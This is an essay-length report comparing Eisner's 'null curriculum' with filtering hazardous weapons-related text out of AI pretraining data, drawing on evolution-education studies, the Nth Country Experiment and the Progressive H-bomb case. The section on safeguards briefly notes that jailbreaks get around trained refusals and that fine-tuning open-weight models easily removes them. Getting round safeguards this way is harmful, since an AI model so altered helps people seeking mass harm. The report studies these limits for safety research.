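# The null curriculum as a model for withholding hazardous knowledge from AI training data

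## The null curriculum and the filtering of training data

The null curriculum consists of the facts, subjects and habits of thought that a school does not teach. Elliot Eisner, a professor of education and art at Stanford University, introduced the term in *The Educational Imagination* (1979), and education scholars have used it since. Some developers of language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, now make similar omissions deliberately by removing text about hazardous subjects, such as biological weapons, from the data used to train their models. This practice, called data filtering, is meant to leave the models unable to help someone who wants to cause mass harm.

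Leaving a subject out of the curriculum does not guarantee that pupils stay ignorant of it. They may learn it at home or work it out from related subjects. Similarly, a language model may be able to infer some of the excluded facts from the enormous amount of text that remains in its training data. Anyone who relies on data filtering needs to know how often this happens. Eisner's idea of the null curriculum, together with the criticism it attracted, offers a way to frame that question.

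### Eisner's three curricula

Eisner held that every school teaches three curricula. The explicit curriculum is the published one, including programmes of study, syllabuses, and lesson plans with stated goals. The implicit curriculum, which many writers prefer to call "hidden", is what pupils absorb from how the school is run. Madden and Vera Cruz, in *Integrating Eisner's Conceptualization of Curriculum with the Four "I's" of Systemic Racism*, trace it to the relationship between teacher and student, the texts and pictures a school selects, and the behaviour it rewards. Eisner's own examples include punctuality and a willingness to work hard at tasks that bring no immediate enjoyment. The null curriculum is whatever the school leaves out.

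The standard examples come from history and politics. Open Oregon's *Curriculum and Academic Standards*, a textbook for future teachers, describes a class that studies the Oregon Trail as a story of westward progress and hears nothing of its impact on Native peoples. It also gives the example of a biology course that leaves out Darwin. Madden and Vera Cruz offer a more instructive example from mathematics. Schools credit the theorem about right-angled triangles to Pythagoras, although people in China and India knew the relationship in his lifetime and the Babylonians knew it more than a thousand years earlier. Pupils who never hear this miss part of the history and also wrongly conclude, from the material they do get, that mathematics was the work of Greek men.

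Eisner divided the null curriculum into two dimensions, subject matter and intellectual processes. In *Who Decides What Schools Teach?* (1990), Eisner named anthropology, law, child development, political science and feminist studies as subjects that had never become mainstream in American schools. Intellectual processes are the kinds of thinking that a school exercises or neglects. According to Cahapay's *Revisiting the Functions of Curriculum Theory* (2020), Eisner sorted these into cognitive, affective and psychomotor, or roughly thinking, feeling and bodily skill. Eisner complained that schools had reduced thinking to the kind that can be expressed in words and numbers. Madden and Vera Cruz give the example of a science class that tests the water of a local river. The pupils write a hypothesis, collect samples and measure acidity and cloudiness. They could also learn to judge the water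 by the plants and animals that depend on it, and pupils who never do this lack a method as well as some facts.

Eisner argued that ignorance "is not simply a neutral void" because what people never learned affects the options they can consider, the alternatives they can examine and the perspectives from which they can see a problem. *Null Curriculum* (2024), a State University of New York thesis on elementary social studies, quotes the phrase from a later edition of his book. Later writers often repeat the claim, but it is an argument about schooling, not an experimental result.

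### The trouble with defining an absence

The list of things a school does not teach is endless. Hardly any school teaches falconry or the bus timetable of a city on another continent, and nobody would call those gaps a curriculum. Flinders, Noddings and Thornton argued in the journal *Curriculum Inquiry* in 1986 that one can identify a null curriculum only in relation to what somebody values as educationally significant. Two people with different values can therefore find different null curricula in the same school timetable without either misreading it. The three concluded that the notion has no precise definition, but they still thought it useful to people who develop and evaluate courses.

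Scholars still disagree about whether null curricula can be identified. Cahapay describes one camp that uses the concept as a tool of social criticism and denies that anyone can point to a null curriculum as an object, because what counts as missing depends on the observer. Another camp continues to identify and catalogue null curricula. *Innovation in Cognition and Conceptual Development of Null Curriculum*, a study in Persian, sorts them into seven types (neglected, omitted, demoded, distorted, sterilized, overused and prohibited) and allows that they can be intentional or accidental.

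A subtler change in the definition matters more for AI. Eisner wrote of "what schools do not teach", while Cahapay gives the definition as what is "not taught and not learned" and credits it to Eisner. *A Study on the Construction of Null Curriculum* (Tseng and Huang, 2024), which examines the subject from the perspective of junior high school students in Taiwan, likewise refers to the "non-experienced" and the "non-learned". MESHGuides' online teachers' guide, *Null Curriculum (also known as Excluded Curriculum)*, even includes things that the learner fails to learn.

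The addition turns a fact about what is taught into a claim about what pupils learn. In Cahapay's scheme, pupils learn the overt curriculum because teachers teach it, they learn the hidden curriculum although nobody teaches it, and the null curriculum is neither taught nor learned. Reading the syllabus is enough to establish that something isn't taught, but establishing that pupils haven't learned it requires examining them. Similarly, a developer who filters a corpus knows that the material was left out, but can only hope that the model hasn't learned it. Cahapay's definition assumes that it hasn't, so Eisner's narrower wording is safer to apply to training data.

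### What a language model learns, and where the knowledge sits

A language model is a large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called parameters or "weights". In pretraining, the first and longest stage of building it, a program runs the model over a huge body of text, the pretraining corpus. Most of that text comes from the web. *Towards Safer Pretraining* (2025) lists Common Crawl, C4 and FineWeb as typical sources. *Is there a safe version of the common crawl?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives the size of Common Crawl as about 400 terabytes.

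The program breaks the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each point the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. If it gave probability *p* to the token that does come next, the penalty, called the "loss", is −log *p*. The loss is close to zero when *p* is close to one and grows without limit as *p* approaches zero. The program then shifts the parameters slightly in the direction that would have reduced the loss, and repeats the process. The article *Deep Ignorance* describes a filtering experiment that EleutherAI, a group that does open AI research, ran with the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford. The models in the experiment had 6.9 billion parameters and were trained on 550 billion tokens. Some commercial models are far larger.

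If the corpus often mentions that Paris is the capital of France, training shifts the model's parameters towards values that make "Paris" very probable after the words "the capital of France is". Saying that the model knows the fact, or that its parameters store it, means only that the model makes this prediction. The prediction depends on many parameters at once, and those parameters serve other purposes too, so the fact has no separate entry that someone could delete like a row in a database.

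The same penalty favors anything else that improves prediction, so the parameters also come to encode grammar, some arithmetic, and regularities in how substances react or diseases spread. A model can therefore sometimes answer a question whose answer appeared in none of its training documents. Information in the parameters is distinct from information in the prompt, which is the text a user supplies with a request. Researchers call a test closed-book if the model must rely on its parameters alone and open-book if the prompt includes the relevant passage.

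Machine-learning researchers use "curriculum" in a different sense. Curriculum learning is a structured training regime, commonly one that puts easy examples before hard ones. It concerns how training data is arranged, not what filtering leaves out. Campos (2021), in *Curriculum learning for language modeling*, tried a variety of linguistically motivated curricula and found no compelling evidence that they improve the training of language models.

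### Leaving text out, and training a model to refuse

To filter training data, a developer uses software to remove text on a chosen subject from the corpus before pretraining, then trains on the rest. The main targets are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Filters mostly discard whole documents, though *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) tests filtering individual tokens. Discarded documents add no penalty during training, so they don't change the model's parameters.

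Refusal training, a more familiar safeguard than data filtering, takes place after pretraining. The developer trains the model further on examples of dangerous requests being politely refused, so that it learns when to decline. O'Brien states in *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform* that the unsafe knowledge remains in the weights. Users keep finding "jailbreaks", prompts that get around a refusal, and can then obtain that knowledge from the model.

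Developers could instead try to erase the knowledge after pretraining, which researchers call unlearning. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, says that existing unlearning methods can have difficulty fully removing harmful content without impairing other capabilities. Its researchers used a classifier, a program that sorts text into categories, to find potentially harmful information in the pretraining data. They removed that information and pretrained models from scratch on the remaining data.

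The choice between these safeguards matters most for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, run and alter. A company that keeps a model on its own servers can monitor incoming requests and block some of them, but nobody can do that for a copy on a stranger's computer. The stranger can also fine-tune the model, meaning train it a little further on text of their own choosing, and O'Brien notes that this easily removes a trained refusal. EleutherAI therefore argues for filtering, reasoning that even a fully jailbroken model is unlikely to be much help if it never had the dangerous knowledge. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), the paper on the same experiment, states the goal as making models "robustly ignorant" of the targeted biology.

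### Where the comparison holds and where it gives way

Calling the excluded material a model's null curriculum is an analogy, and it can fail at several points. Writers on AI have drawn looser analogies. *The Upbringing Problem in AI*, a personal blog post, compares training to upbringing and treats omission as no less powerful than misinformation, focusing on the many languages that are under-represented in training data. CleanTechnica's *The AI Knowledge Trap* (2025) makes a similar complaint about oral histories and less dominant languages, whose absence, it argues, marginalizes people. Both pieces treat missing material as a loss, and neither discusses developers who remove hazardous text to keep a model ignorant.

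In schools, no single person or group decides what to leave out. Eisner blamed omissions on tradition, textbooks that "strive to alienate no one", standardized tests, and subject associations that protect their own subjects' place in the curriculum. When the American Anthropological Association wrote a course for secondary schools in the 1960s, it had to disguise the course as social studies. Open Oregon adds parents, legislators, lobby groups, and individual teachers in their own classrooms. A training-data filter, by contrast, has identifiable makers and a stated reason. EleutherAI's team began with a list of about 6,000 terms that seldom occur outside discussions of the targeted biology.

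That partly weakens the objection by Flinders, Noddings and Thornton, because the material somebody removed can be identified among the endless things a model has never read. But developers with different worries, or different ways of measuring them, would create a different null curriculum from the same corpus. EleutherAI's team used WMDP-Bio, a set of about 1,200 multiple-choice questions on knowledge that a person would need before posing a biological risk. The team acknowledges that this knowledge is a proxy and is not unsafe in itself.

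Open Oregon asserts that students notice what their school never mentions, although it offers no evidence. It is less clear whether a model would notice what was filtered from its training data. Refusal training marks a subject as forbidden by showing the model many requests it should turn down, but filtering gives no such signal. Filtering does leave traces of the subject, since EleutherAI's filter was triggered only when a document contained at least two of the listed terms. A filtered model may well have read that a field exists, who works in it and why governments worry about it, with little of the substance. It is often harder for outsiders to find out what a model wasn't taught than for parents to find out what a school leaves out, because parents can at least ask for the syllabus. EleutherAI observes that although some companies report filtering for safety, none describes its methods,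 the amount of data it removes or the measured effect on what the model can do.

Schools and AI developers differ in how much they control other sources of knowledge. A school controls only a few hours of the day, and its pupils can learn from families, friends, libraries and telephones throughout their schooling. A model in pretraining learns only from the corpus, which gives its developer more control than any education ministry has ever had. The developer loses this control when the model goes into use, because people can then paste documents into the prompt, connect the model to a search engine or, if the weights are open, fine-tune it on the texts that the developer removed.

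The analogy is weakest on Eisner's second dimension, ways of thinking. Eisner cared about these as much as about missing subjects, and a pupil who lacks the method cannot easily find the facts. Developers filter by subject matter and try hard to leave everything else alone. EleutherAI's team checked its filtered models on four general tests of knowledge, language and common sense, and counted an unchanged score as a success. A successfully filtered model has therefore been trained without certain texts but keeps its general methods more or less intact. This looks like one of the easier kinds of ignorance to overcome by reasoning, provided that the missing facts can be inferred.

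Educationists nearly always count an omission as a loss, and a pupil who works out what the textbook skipped reflects well on the school. *Reimagining the Null Curriculum*, an article from the American educators' association ASCD, proposes to remedy silence about racism and hate by teaching about them. By contrast, a developer who filters hazardous material out of training data wants the model to stay ignorant of it, so the safeguard has failed if the model works out what was excluded.

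Eisner's thesis largely survives this reversal, because deliberately keeping a model ignorant can still have unwanted effects. Wang, Finlayson and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data*, point out that removing risky text altogether limits a model's ability to recognise harmful or sensitive content and respond to it properly. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* raises the same worry, that a model might need to know about a hazard to refuse requests about it. The evidence it cites comes from toxic language. Models trained on proportionally less toxic text produced less of it, but developers then found it harder to align the models' responses to toxic queries. It is uncertain how far this applies to weapons. Recognising a dangerous laboratory request is a different skill from recognising an insult, and it may need only the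 surface knowledge that filters tend to leave in the data.

Wang and colleagues propose a compromise: training the model to understand high-risk text without learning to generate it. This is attractive for insults but less suitable for information about weapons, where understanding is mainly what the developer hoped to withhold.

The literature on the null curriculum helps least with inference. Writers who define the null curriculum as what is not learned rule inference out by definition, and Eisner was concerned with what ignorance prevents. The Pythagoras example does at least show that learners extrapolate beyond what they have read, sometimes wrongly. A language model is trained only to predict what comes next, so it ought to extrapolate a good deal. If a filtered model pieces together an excluded fact from ordinary chemistry textbooks, the fact moves from the null curriculum to the hidden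 one in Cahapay's scheme, because the model has learned it without being taught it. Somebody would have to question the model to discover this, since the fact would still be missing from every document in the corpus.

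## What people work out about subjects withheld from them

Schools and governments withheld knowledge from people long before AI developers did, and in a few cases someone later checked what those people had learned anyway. The results were mixed. American pupils whose states cut evolution from the science curriculum knew less about it, and as adults they were much less likely to accept it. But during the Cold War a few young physicists, and later a journalist, worked out a surprising amount about closely guarded military secrets, mainly from open sources. None of them built anything, and sociologists of science have argued that building is most of the difficulty.

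### Evolution in American science standards

US states publish science standards that set out what public school pupils should master in each grade. Between 2000 and 2009, 22 states expanded their standards' coverage of evolution and 15 reduced it. In *Evolution vs. Creationism in the Classroom*, the economist Benjamin Arold (2022) treated these changes as a natural experiment. He took earlier reviewers' scores for each state's coverage of evolution and rescaled them to run from 0 (no coverage, or a creationist version) to 1 (very comprehensive coverage). He matched pupils to the standards in force when they entered high school, because American schools usually teach evolution in the first year of high school.

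A simple comparison between states would mislead, since states where most people already accept evolution are more likely to require schools to teach it. Arold instead compared pupils who started high school before a reform with pupils in the same state who started after it, and set the difference against the change over the same years in states without a reform. For pupil *i* in state *s*, who started high school in year *t* and took the test or survey in year *u*, the model is:

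outcome = β · score(*s*, *t*) + γ · X(*i*) + δ(*s*) + λ(*t*) + θ(*u*) + error

The term δ controls for lasting differences between states, λ for national differences between year groups, θ for national differences between test years, and X for personal characteristics such as parental education. The coefficient β is then the effect of moving from a score of 0 to a score of 1. The method works only if the exact timing of reforms is more or less accidental. Arold argues that it is, because it depends on election calendars and on when state education board members' terms end.

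| Outcome | People in the sample | Average | Effect of a score of 1 instead of 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evolution questions answered correctly in grade 12 | over 15,000 public-school pupils | 32% | +5.8 percentage points |
| Belief in evolution as an adult | over 1,800 adults | 58% | +33.3 percentage points |
| Working in the life sciences | over 6 million adults | about 0.15% | +0.035 percentage points |

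The effect on knowledge is smaller than one might expect. The average pupil in the sample studied under standards that scored 0.65, so a straight-line reading of the figures implies that pupils would answer about 28% of the questions correctly under the emptiest standards, which score 0, and about 34% under the fullest, which score 1. The 28% does not measure how much pupils picked up elsewhere, because the questions were hard and some of the correct answers may have been guesses.

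One reason is that teachers can cover a topic that their state's standards neglect, or skip one that the standards require. According to the American Society for Cell Biology, 51% of public high school biology teachers in 2007 emphasised the scientific consensus on evolution and gave no credence to creationism. By 2019 the figure was 67%. Many pupils in low-scoring states must therefore have heard about evolution in class, so Arold's estimate probably understates the effect of omitting a topic completely. A filter that removes most of the material it targets leaves a much bigger gap than a revised standard does.

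The estimated effect on belief is large but imprecise. With a sample this small, the reported p-value of 0.003 implies a margin of error of roughly 20 points either way. The estimate also doesn't isolate the effect of omission, because a score of 0 can mean that pupils heard creationist objections rather than nothing. People can also understand a theory well without believing it.

Arold ran several checks for other explanations. The reforms had no detectable effect on pupils' knowledge of other scientific topics, on adults' religious or political attitudes, or on the numbers working in any of 25 non-scientific fields. In private schools, which have never had to follow the standards, the estimated effect on knowledge was close to zero, though too imprecise to distinguish from the effect in public schools. Arold also analysed the two groups of states separately, using a method that guards against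 a known bias in such comparisons. Knowledge fell by 5.6 points in the states that cut evolution. In the states that expanded it, the gains were small and statistically insignificant until Arold dropped the people with the most extreme scores. The evidence is so far firmer for cuts, which matter more here. Arold (2024) later published the study in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* with the same three main findings.

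The result on careers comes about as close as any to testing Eisner's claim that what people never learned limits the options they consider. The absolute effect is tiny because few adults work in the life sciences, but it amounts to 23% of the average share who do. In biology alone, it exceeds 39%.

The pupils Arold studied had no particular reason to work out what their course left out. Hardly any fifteen-year-old tries to reconstruct natural selection from the rest of the biology course. Finding out what people can infer when they try requires a case in which they were given that task.

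### Three physicists and the open literature

In the spring of 1964 the Lawrence Radiation Laboratory at Livermore, California, which designed nuclear weapons for the US government, began a secret project called the Nth Country Experiment. Intelligence analysts had been asking which country would be the next to acquire the bomb, and "Nth" stood for that country. The National Security Archive (2025), a research organisation that obtains and publishes declassified documents, has compiled what the government has released about the project.

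The laboratory chose two physicists with new doctorates, David Dobson and David Pipkorn. A third, Robert Selden, joined in March 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year. Their task was to produce a "credible nuclear weapons design" that could significantly affect a small nation's foreign relations. They could read anything unclassified and use the laboratory's computers, but the rules required them to conscientiously avoid classified information. They held security clearances only because American law treats any weapon design as secret from the moment it is created.

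The supervisors communicated with the team only in writing, so that nobody could pick up a hint from "raised eyebrows or surprised expressions". People who test filtered models need a similar precaution, because the wording of a question can supply part of the answer.

The laboratory had expected the work to take a year, but the team needed about three, working part-time. It staged a "hypothetical test" of the finished design in April 1967. Dobson and Selden learned that they had succeeded only after their final briefing at Livermore, when James Frank, a veteran weapons designer who edited the project's report, told them that the device would have made "a pretty impressive bang". Robert Fulton also called the design workable in *Briefing on Nth Country Study*, a State Department memorandum announcing a presentation of the results.

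Outsiders can't check this verdict. Nobody built the device, and the experts who judged the design worked for the laboratory that ran the project. The Department of Energy has blacked out the report's main conclusions and its whole bibliography, so it's unclear how much the team found in print and how much it had to derive. The report also has a section on what the three men knew beforehand and on possible security leaks they came across at the laboratory and in the open literature, but censors removed the substance of that too. The physicists may therefore have already known, or come across, a little of what they were supposed to work out.

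The project was also a single trial with an unusually able team. Asked at a briefing whether any three physicists could have done it, Frank suggested not. The laboratory selected its staff strictly and its postdoctoral researchers more strictly, and Frank placed these three in the top quarter of American physicists with doctorates. The project took three years, but the team acknowledged that a less ambitious design would have taken much less time, and two reviewers, F. S. Eby and Lawrence Germain, remarked that a real government might care more about quick results than about an appealing scientific problem.

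In their report, the physicists compared themselves with the scientists of the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs. The wartime scientists were more numerous, more experienced and more strongly motivated, but Dobson and colleagues had two decades of newer publications on the relevant physics and knew that a bomb could be built. That knowledge matters because someone who knows that a problem has a solution can treat each failure as a mistake to correct, rather than wonder whether to give up.

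### A journalist and the hydrogen bomb

Twelve years later the freelance journalist Howard Morland tried something similar without a laboratory. *The Progressive*, a small left-wing monthly, had commissioned him to write about the secrecy surrounding nuclear weapons. He had a degree in economics and had taken five undergraduate courses in physics and chemistry. Over six months he pieced together an account of how a hydrogen bomb works, partly by touring weapons plants and interviewing employees with the Department of Energy's permission. In March 1979 the editors sent the department a draft, and the government sued to stop them from printing it.

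The two sides disagreed about whether there was still a secret to protect. The magazine's lawyers said that any diligent person could find the same information, and one of their witnesses swore that a competent physicist could derive it from an encyclopedia article. Hans Bethe, a Nobel laureate in physics who testified for the government, said that the public literature did not contain the concepts in the draft and doubted that scientists outside the weapons programmes knew them. The government also argued that facts that are harmless separately can become dangerous when combined. That argument applies fairly well to data filtering, because a filter that judges documents one at a time will pass every harmless piece.

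In *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979), district judge Robert Warren sided with the government and barred *The Progressive* from printing the technical passages of an article. He found that the article contained concepts that were not in the public realm. Even where the information was public, he reasoned, the article's author had needed enough expertise to tell relevant facts from irrelevant ones, and had to ask the right questions or make the right guesses. Warren cited G. I. Taylor, who calculated the power of the first nuclear explosion from a photograph in *Life* magazine, as an example of what a skilled person can do. He also described how French physicists in the late 1930s overlooked a step that now seems elementary in their work on chain reactions, and how no other nuclear physicist noticed for about a year.

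Warren feared that the article would let a medium-sized country skip dead ends and finish sooner. He did not consider it a do-it-yourself guide, because a country would still need a large, sophisticated industry and a group of resourceful scientists.

The injunction lasted about six months. Physicists at Argonne National Laboratory wrote to a senator, identifying published sources for the supposed secret, and the Department of Energy classified their letter. Seven newspapers published it anyway, according to Middle Tennessee State University's First Amendment encyclopedia. Charles Hansen, a computer programmer who collected information about nuclear weapons as a hobby, then wrote a letter describing how much could be deduced from public sources. A Wisconsin newspaper printed it in September, and the government dropped its case. *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979) ended in the U.S.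 Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit with a dismissal on 1 October, and the judges never decided who had been right about the public record. The magazine published the article in November.

It remains uncertain how much of the secret Morland inferred. Some of the insiders may have revealed some of it. During the case, a researcher found a weapons report in the Los Alamos library that the government had declassified by mistake, and Morland later used it to correct the article. Calling all of this "public material" hides the difference between reading a leaked secret and working it out. Developers face the same ambiguity when a filtered model gives a correct answer, since the filter may have missed a document.

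The best evidence that Morland had got the design substantially right was the government's own reaction, and the Argonne physicists complained that officials had in effect confirmed the design by objecting to it. But George Rathjens, the MIT professor who alerted the government to the draft, had for years challenged graduate students to produce a workable design for a hydrogen bomb, and none had managed it. Their failure is less well known. Because people remember the successes, a few famous cases are a poor guide to how often such attempts succeed.

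### Why a design is not a device

Frank, who had judged the Livermore design a success, did not believe the secret of the bomb would fit on a few sheets of paper. At a briefing, Frank told the officials that stolen blueprints might convey some basic facts, but that most technical people would expect understanding to be much harder to transfer. In 1995 the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi developed this idea into a full argument in the *American Journal of Sociology*. *Learning to build the bomb*, in Physics Today, gives their definitions. Explicit knowledge is whatever people can put into words or symbols, and so store and copy. Tacit knowledge is what people have not put into words, and perhaps cannot.

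The idea of tacit knowledge comes from the chemist Michael Polanyi, who observed that "we can know more than we can tell". Michael Dennis, in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, illustrates it with the cyclotron, an early machine for smashing atoms. Its inventors at Berkeley published many papers about it, but other laboratories often failed to build one until they hired somebody who had worked on the original. Even Merle Tuve, one of the best experimental physicists of the 1930s, brought in a Berkeley graduate to be sure of success.

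Nuclear weapons have a similar history. Soviet scientists had documents from Klaus Fuchs, a spy inside the Manhattan Project, but still took four years to build a copy, slightly longer than the original project. Britain had Fuchs himself and other scientists who had worked at Los Alamos, but it also ran into difficulties. Pakistan reportedly received blueprints from China in 1982, but they seem to have done little to speed up its programme. When Livermore opened in 1952, its designers had access to everything Los Alamos had written down, but their first two tests failed, and one of the explosions was too weak to knock down the tower that held the device.

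Dobson and Selden finished a design on paper without needing materials, the skill to machine and assemble them, or the experience to judge which small departures from the plan will ruin the result. Building a weapon from the design requires all three. Dennis says it takes roughly ten years to turn an excellent astrophysicist into a creative weapons designer, and that the United States had only about 50 such people at the height of the Cold War. The report on the Nth Country Experiment gave a typical estimate of $60 million for a plant to produce the nuclear material, plus $10 million a year and several hundred staff to run it.

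Skills that exist only in people disappear when those people retire without training successors. In *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, a newspaper article for the fiftieth anniversary of Hiroshima, MacKenzie and Spinardi concluded that nuclear weapons could in a sense be uninvented. Nick Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, treats the gradual loss of tacit knowledge as part of making disarmament hard to reverse.

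Livermore's early failures are weaker evidence for this argument than they look, because its designers were deliberately trying new materials and techniques. Dennis himself thinks that a lack of tacit knowledge makes a weapons programme slower, costlier and more prone to early failure, but is unlikely to stop it. The barrier also falls over time as manufacturers build the skill into equipment. Dennis's example is PCR, the standard method of copying DNA. At first each laboratory needed a technician with "golden hands" to make it work, but now laboratories buy a machine. Much of the filtering of AI training data targets biology, so it would be unwise to assume that laboratory skills will stay as scarce as they once were.

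### What a language model has in common with the physicists

The main difference between the pupils and the physicists was that the pupils were following a course, while the physicists worked for years on one question. A filtered model can be in either position, depending on the user. A request for a quick answer mostly tests what the model learned in training, much as the grade 12 science test did with the pupils. A user who sets the model a long problem, with room to try and discard ideas, is asking for something closer to the Livermore project. A developer who runs only quick tests could therefore conclude that a model can't reach an answer when it just hasn't had time to work it out.

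Broad training helps people work out subjects withheld from them. Dobson and colleagues succeeded with a general education in physics, and developers who filter by subject try to keep equivalent general knowledge in the training data. That data covers far more than any physicist has read. But Rathjens's students showed that breadth alone isn't enough. It also takes the ability to recognise which facts matter, and only testing can establish how well a given model does that.

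Knowing that an answer exists carries over almost completely from people to AI models. Filters tend to leave passing mentions of a weapon in the training data, and even if they didn't, the user's question would reveal that an answer exists.

A filtered model is worse off than the physicists in its access to the literature. They could return to the library whenever they were stuck and check their calculations on a computer. A model working closed-book has to rely on what it retained from training, which may be patchy on details that appeared only once or twice. Giving the model a search engine removes this disadvantage.

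How much people can work out also depends on the subject. Much of nuclear physics consists of systematic facts, which follow from general rules, so people who know those rules well can work out many of the facts. The team could not have used physics to work out an arbitrary fact, such as the combination of the laboratory's safe.

Filtering cannot remove tacit knowledge from a model, because by definition nobody has written it down, so it is missing from the unfiltered corpus too. The need for tacit knowledge still protects the public, since a person who gets a correct design from a model has to build the thing, but that protection would exist without filtering. To measure what filtering achieved, a developer should compare the filtered model with an otherwise identical unfiltered one, because users of either model would face the same practical difficulties in the lab.

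## Choosing what to exclude: facts that must be read and facts that can be derived

A developer can predict part of a filter's effect before training a model. Deleting every statement of a fact keeps the model ignorant of it if the model could only have learned it by reading it, but achieves much less if the model can derive the fact from texts that stay in the corpus. To decide what to exclude, the developer therefore has to ask how much of each hazardous fact the model could derive from the retained texts.

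### Arbitrary and systematic facts

Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, separated arbitrary facts from systematic ones to explain why language models hallucinate, or produce plausible falsehoods. Their example of an arbitrary fact is that Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich for lunch last Tuesday at Salumeria. No rule determines what Wilkins ate, so anyone who hasn't read about it can only guess. Their example of a systematic fact is that 572 is less than 120,523. A model that has learned to compare numbers will get this right even if nobody had written it down before.

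The theory behind the distinction is encouraging for filtering arbitrary facts. Kalai and Vempala assume that false statements vastly outnumber true ones, and that all the statements a model hasn't seen are, on average, equally likely to be true. Under these assumptions, the model can't tell the missing truths from the falsehoods. If it is calibrated, its probabilities match real frequencies, just as it rains on about 30% of the days for which a good forecaster gives a 30% chance. A calibrated model will still produce some unseen statements, but nearly all of them will be false.

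How often this happens depends on how much the training data has missed. Statisticians can estimate that from the facts that appear only once, using a method that I. J. Good published in 1953. A birdwatcher who has seen every species on a list dozens of times has probably seen most of the local birds, while one whose list is full of single sightings will probably see something new tomorrow. For *n* documents that state one fact each:

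once-seen rate μ = (number of facts that appear in exactly one document) / *n*

If 100 facts appear exactly once in 1,000 documents, μ is 0.10, and about one in ten further documents would state a fact that is missing from the first 1,000. Kalai and Vempala prove that, with a probability of at least 99%:

hallucination rate ≥ μ − miscalibration − 300 × (true facts / possible falsehoods) − 7/√*n*

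The last two terms almost vanish when the corpus is large and falsehoods are plentiful. If half of all posts about people's lunches report something that appears nowhere else, a calibrated model will invent about half of the lunches it describes. *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (Miao and Kearns, 2025) reports simulations in which hallucination rose with the once-seen rate, as predicted. Making the model overconfident about facts it had learned well reduced hallucination.

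Few facts are completely arbitrary, however. Kalai and Vempala exclude people who eat the same lunch in the same place every day, because a model could learn the habit. They also note that anyone who reads about the tuna sandwich can infer that Wilkins has eaten at Salumeria.

Scientific measurements often fall between facts that must be read and facts that can be derived. The boiling point of heptane, a component of petrol, looks arbitrary because a chemist has to measure it. But even if a filter removed the figure from every textbook, a reader could estimate it from the neighbouring hydrocarbons, hexane and octane, which boil at about 69°C and 126°C. The midpoint is 97.5°C, and heptane boils at about 98°C. Whether a filter can hide a fact depends at least as much on what stays in the corpus as on the fact itself.

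### When retained facts imply an excluded one

Wu, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models*, studied the clearest case, in which the retained facts logically imply the missing one. They invented 100 people with 400 family relationships and 300 biographical details, and wrote 48 rules for deducing one relationship from others. Suppose someone wants a model to forget that Camila Flores's child is Wyatt Ross. Deleting that statement isn't enough if the model still knows that Wyatt's father is Xavier Ross and that Camila's husband is Xavier Ross. (The rule ignores stepchildren.)

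The general test uses what logicians call the deductive closure, which is everything that someone can reach by applying the rules to the known facts, then to the results, and so on until nothing new appears. If *K* is the set of known facts, *U* the facts removed and *R* the rules, removal hides a fact *k* only if:

*k* is not in closure(*K* without *U*, *R*)

The birth years, birthplaces and jobs of the invented people cannot be derived from any of the 48 rules, so deleting one of these facts is enough to hide it. A family relationship can often be derived in several ways, and hiding it requires deleting enough facts to block all of them. In their search, Wu and colleagues found between 6 and 17 different minimal sets of facts to delete for more than half of the relationships. A set is minimal if deleting only part of it would not hide the relationship.

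The team then tried four unlearning methods on four language models. When used to hide a single fact, the methods either left other facts from which it could be deduced or removed more than 20% of the unrelated facts. A filter might remove fewer unrelated facts, but it faces the same logical problem, since a list of forbidden facts doesn't identify the harmless facts that imply them.

### Measuring the uncertainty that remains

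Most inference narrows the possibilities without settling the matter. Information theory measures this in bits. If the possible answers have probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on, the uncertainty is:

*H* = −(*p*₁ log₂ *p*₁ + *p*₂ log₂ *p*₂ + …)

For *N* equally likely answers, this simplifies to log₂ *N*. Suppose an excluded fact has 16 equally likely answers, which is 4 bits of uncertainty. If the retained texts rule out 14 of them, two remain and the uncertainty falls to 1 bit. The filter removed every statement of the fact, but the retained texts still supplied 3 of the 4 bits. A single guess now succeeds half the time instead of 1 time in 16, and a user who can check the answers needs at most two guesses.

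Shannon (1945) introduced this measure of secrecy in a classified memorandum on codes and called it "equivocation". It measures how uncertain an enemy remains about a message after intercepting the coded version. In data filtering, the retained corpus corresponds to the intercepted text.

The calculation has to cover the whole corpus. One document might contain an encrypted fact and another the key. Either document alone leaves all 4 bits of uncertainty, but together they leave none.

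The number of bits can also mislead. Suppose one answer has a probability of one half and another 1,024 answers share the remaining half equally. The uncertainty is 6 bits, the same as for 64 equally likely answers, but the best guess is right half the time instead of 1 time in 64. A developer who worries about misuse should care more about how often a good guess succeeds, and how many guesses a user can check, than about the average uncertainty.

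Nobody can calculate these quantities for a real corpus and a real hazard, because nobody can list every possible answer and everything the corpus implies about it. Still, the framework separates two problems that are easily confused: the retained material may lack the information needed to settle an answer, or it may contain the information in a form that takes a great deal of work to use. For example, the product of two large primes completely determines them, so the remaining uncertainty is zero, yet finding them can be beyond any existing computer. Shannon distinguished theoretical secrecy, which holds even against an enemy with unlimited time, from practical secrecy, which depends on the solution being difficult.

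Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, built a theory in which the amount of information in data depends on the observer's computing time. Their example is a pseudorandom generator, a program that stretches a short random seed into a long string. A million-bit string made from a 100-bit seed contains at most 100 bits of uncertainty by Shannon's measure, but an observer with limited time who doesn't have the seed sees nearly a million bits of noise. (This assumes that secure generators exist, which cryptographers believe but have not proved.) Finzi and colleagues also show that the total information, in their sense, never rises when the observer gets more time. Secrecy that relies on a computation taking too long can therefore weaken as computers and models improve, even if the corpus doesn't change, though extra computing power can't supply information that is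 neither in the corpus nor derivable from it.

### Plausible guesses at the frontier

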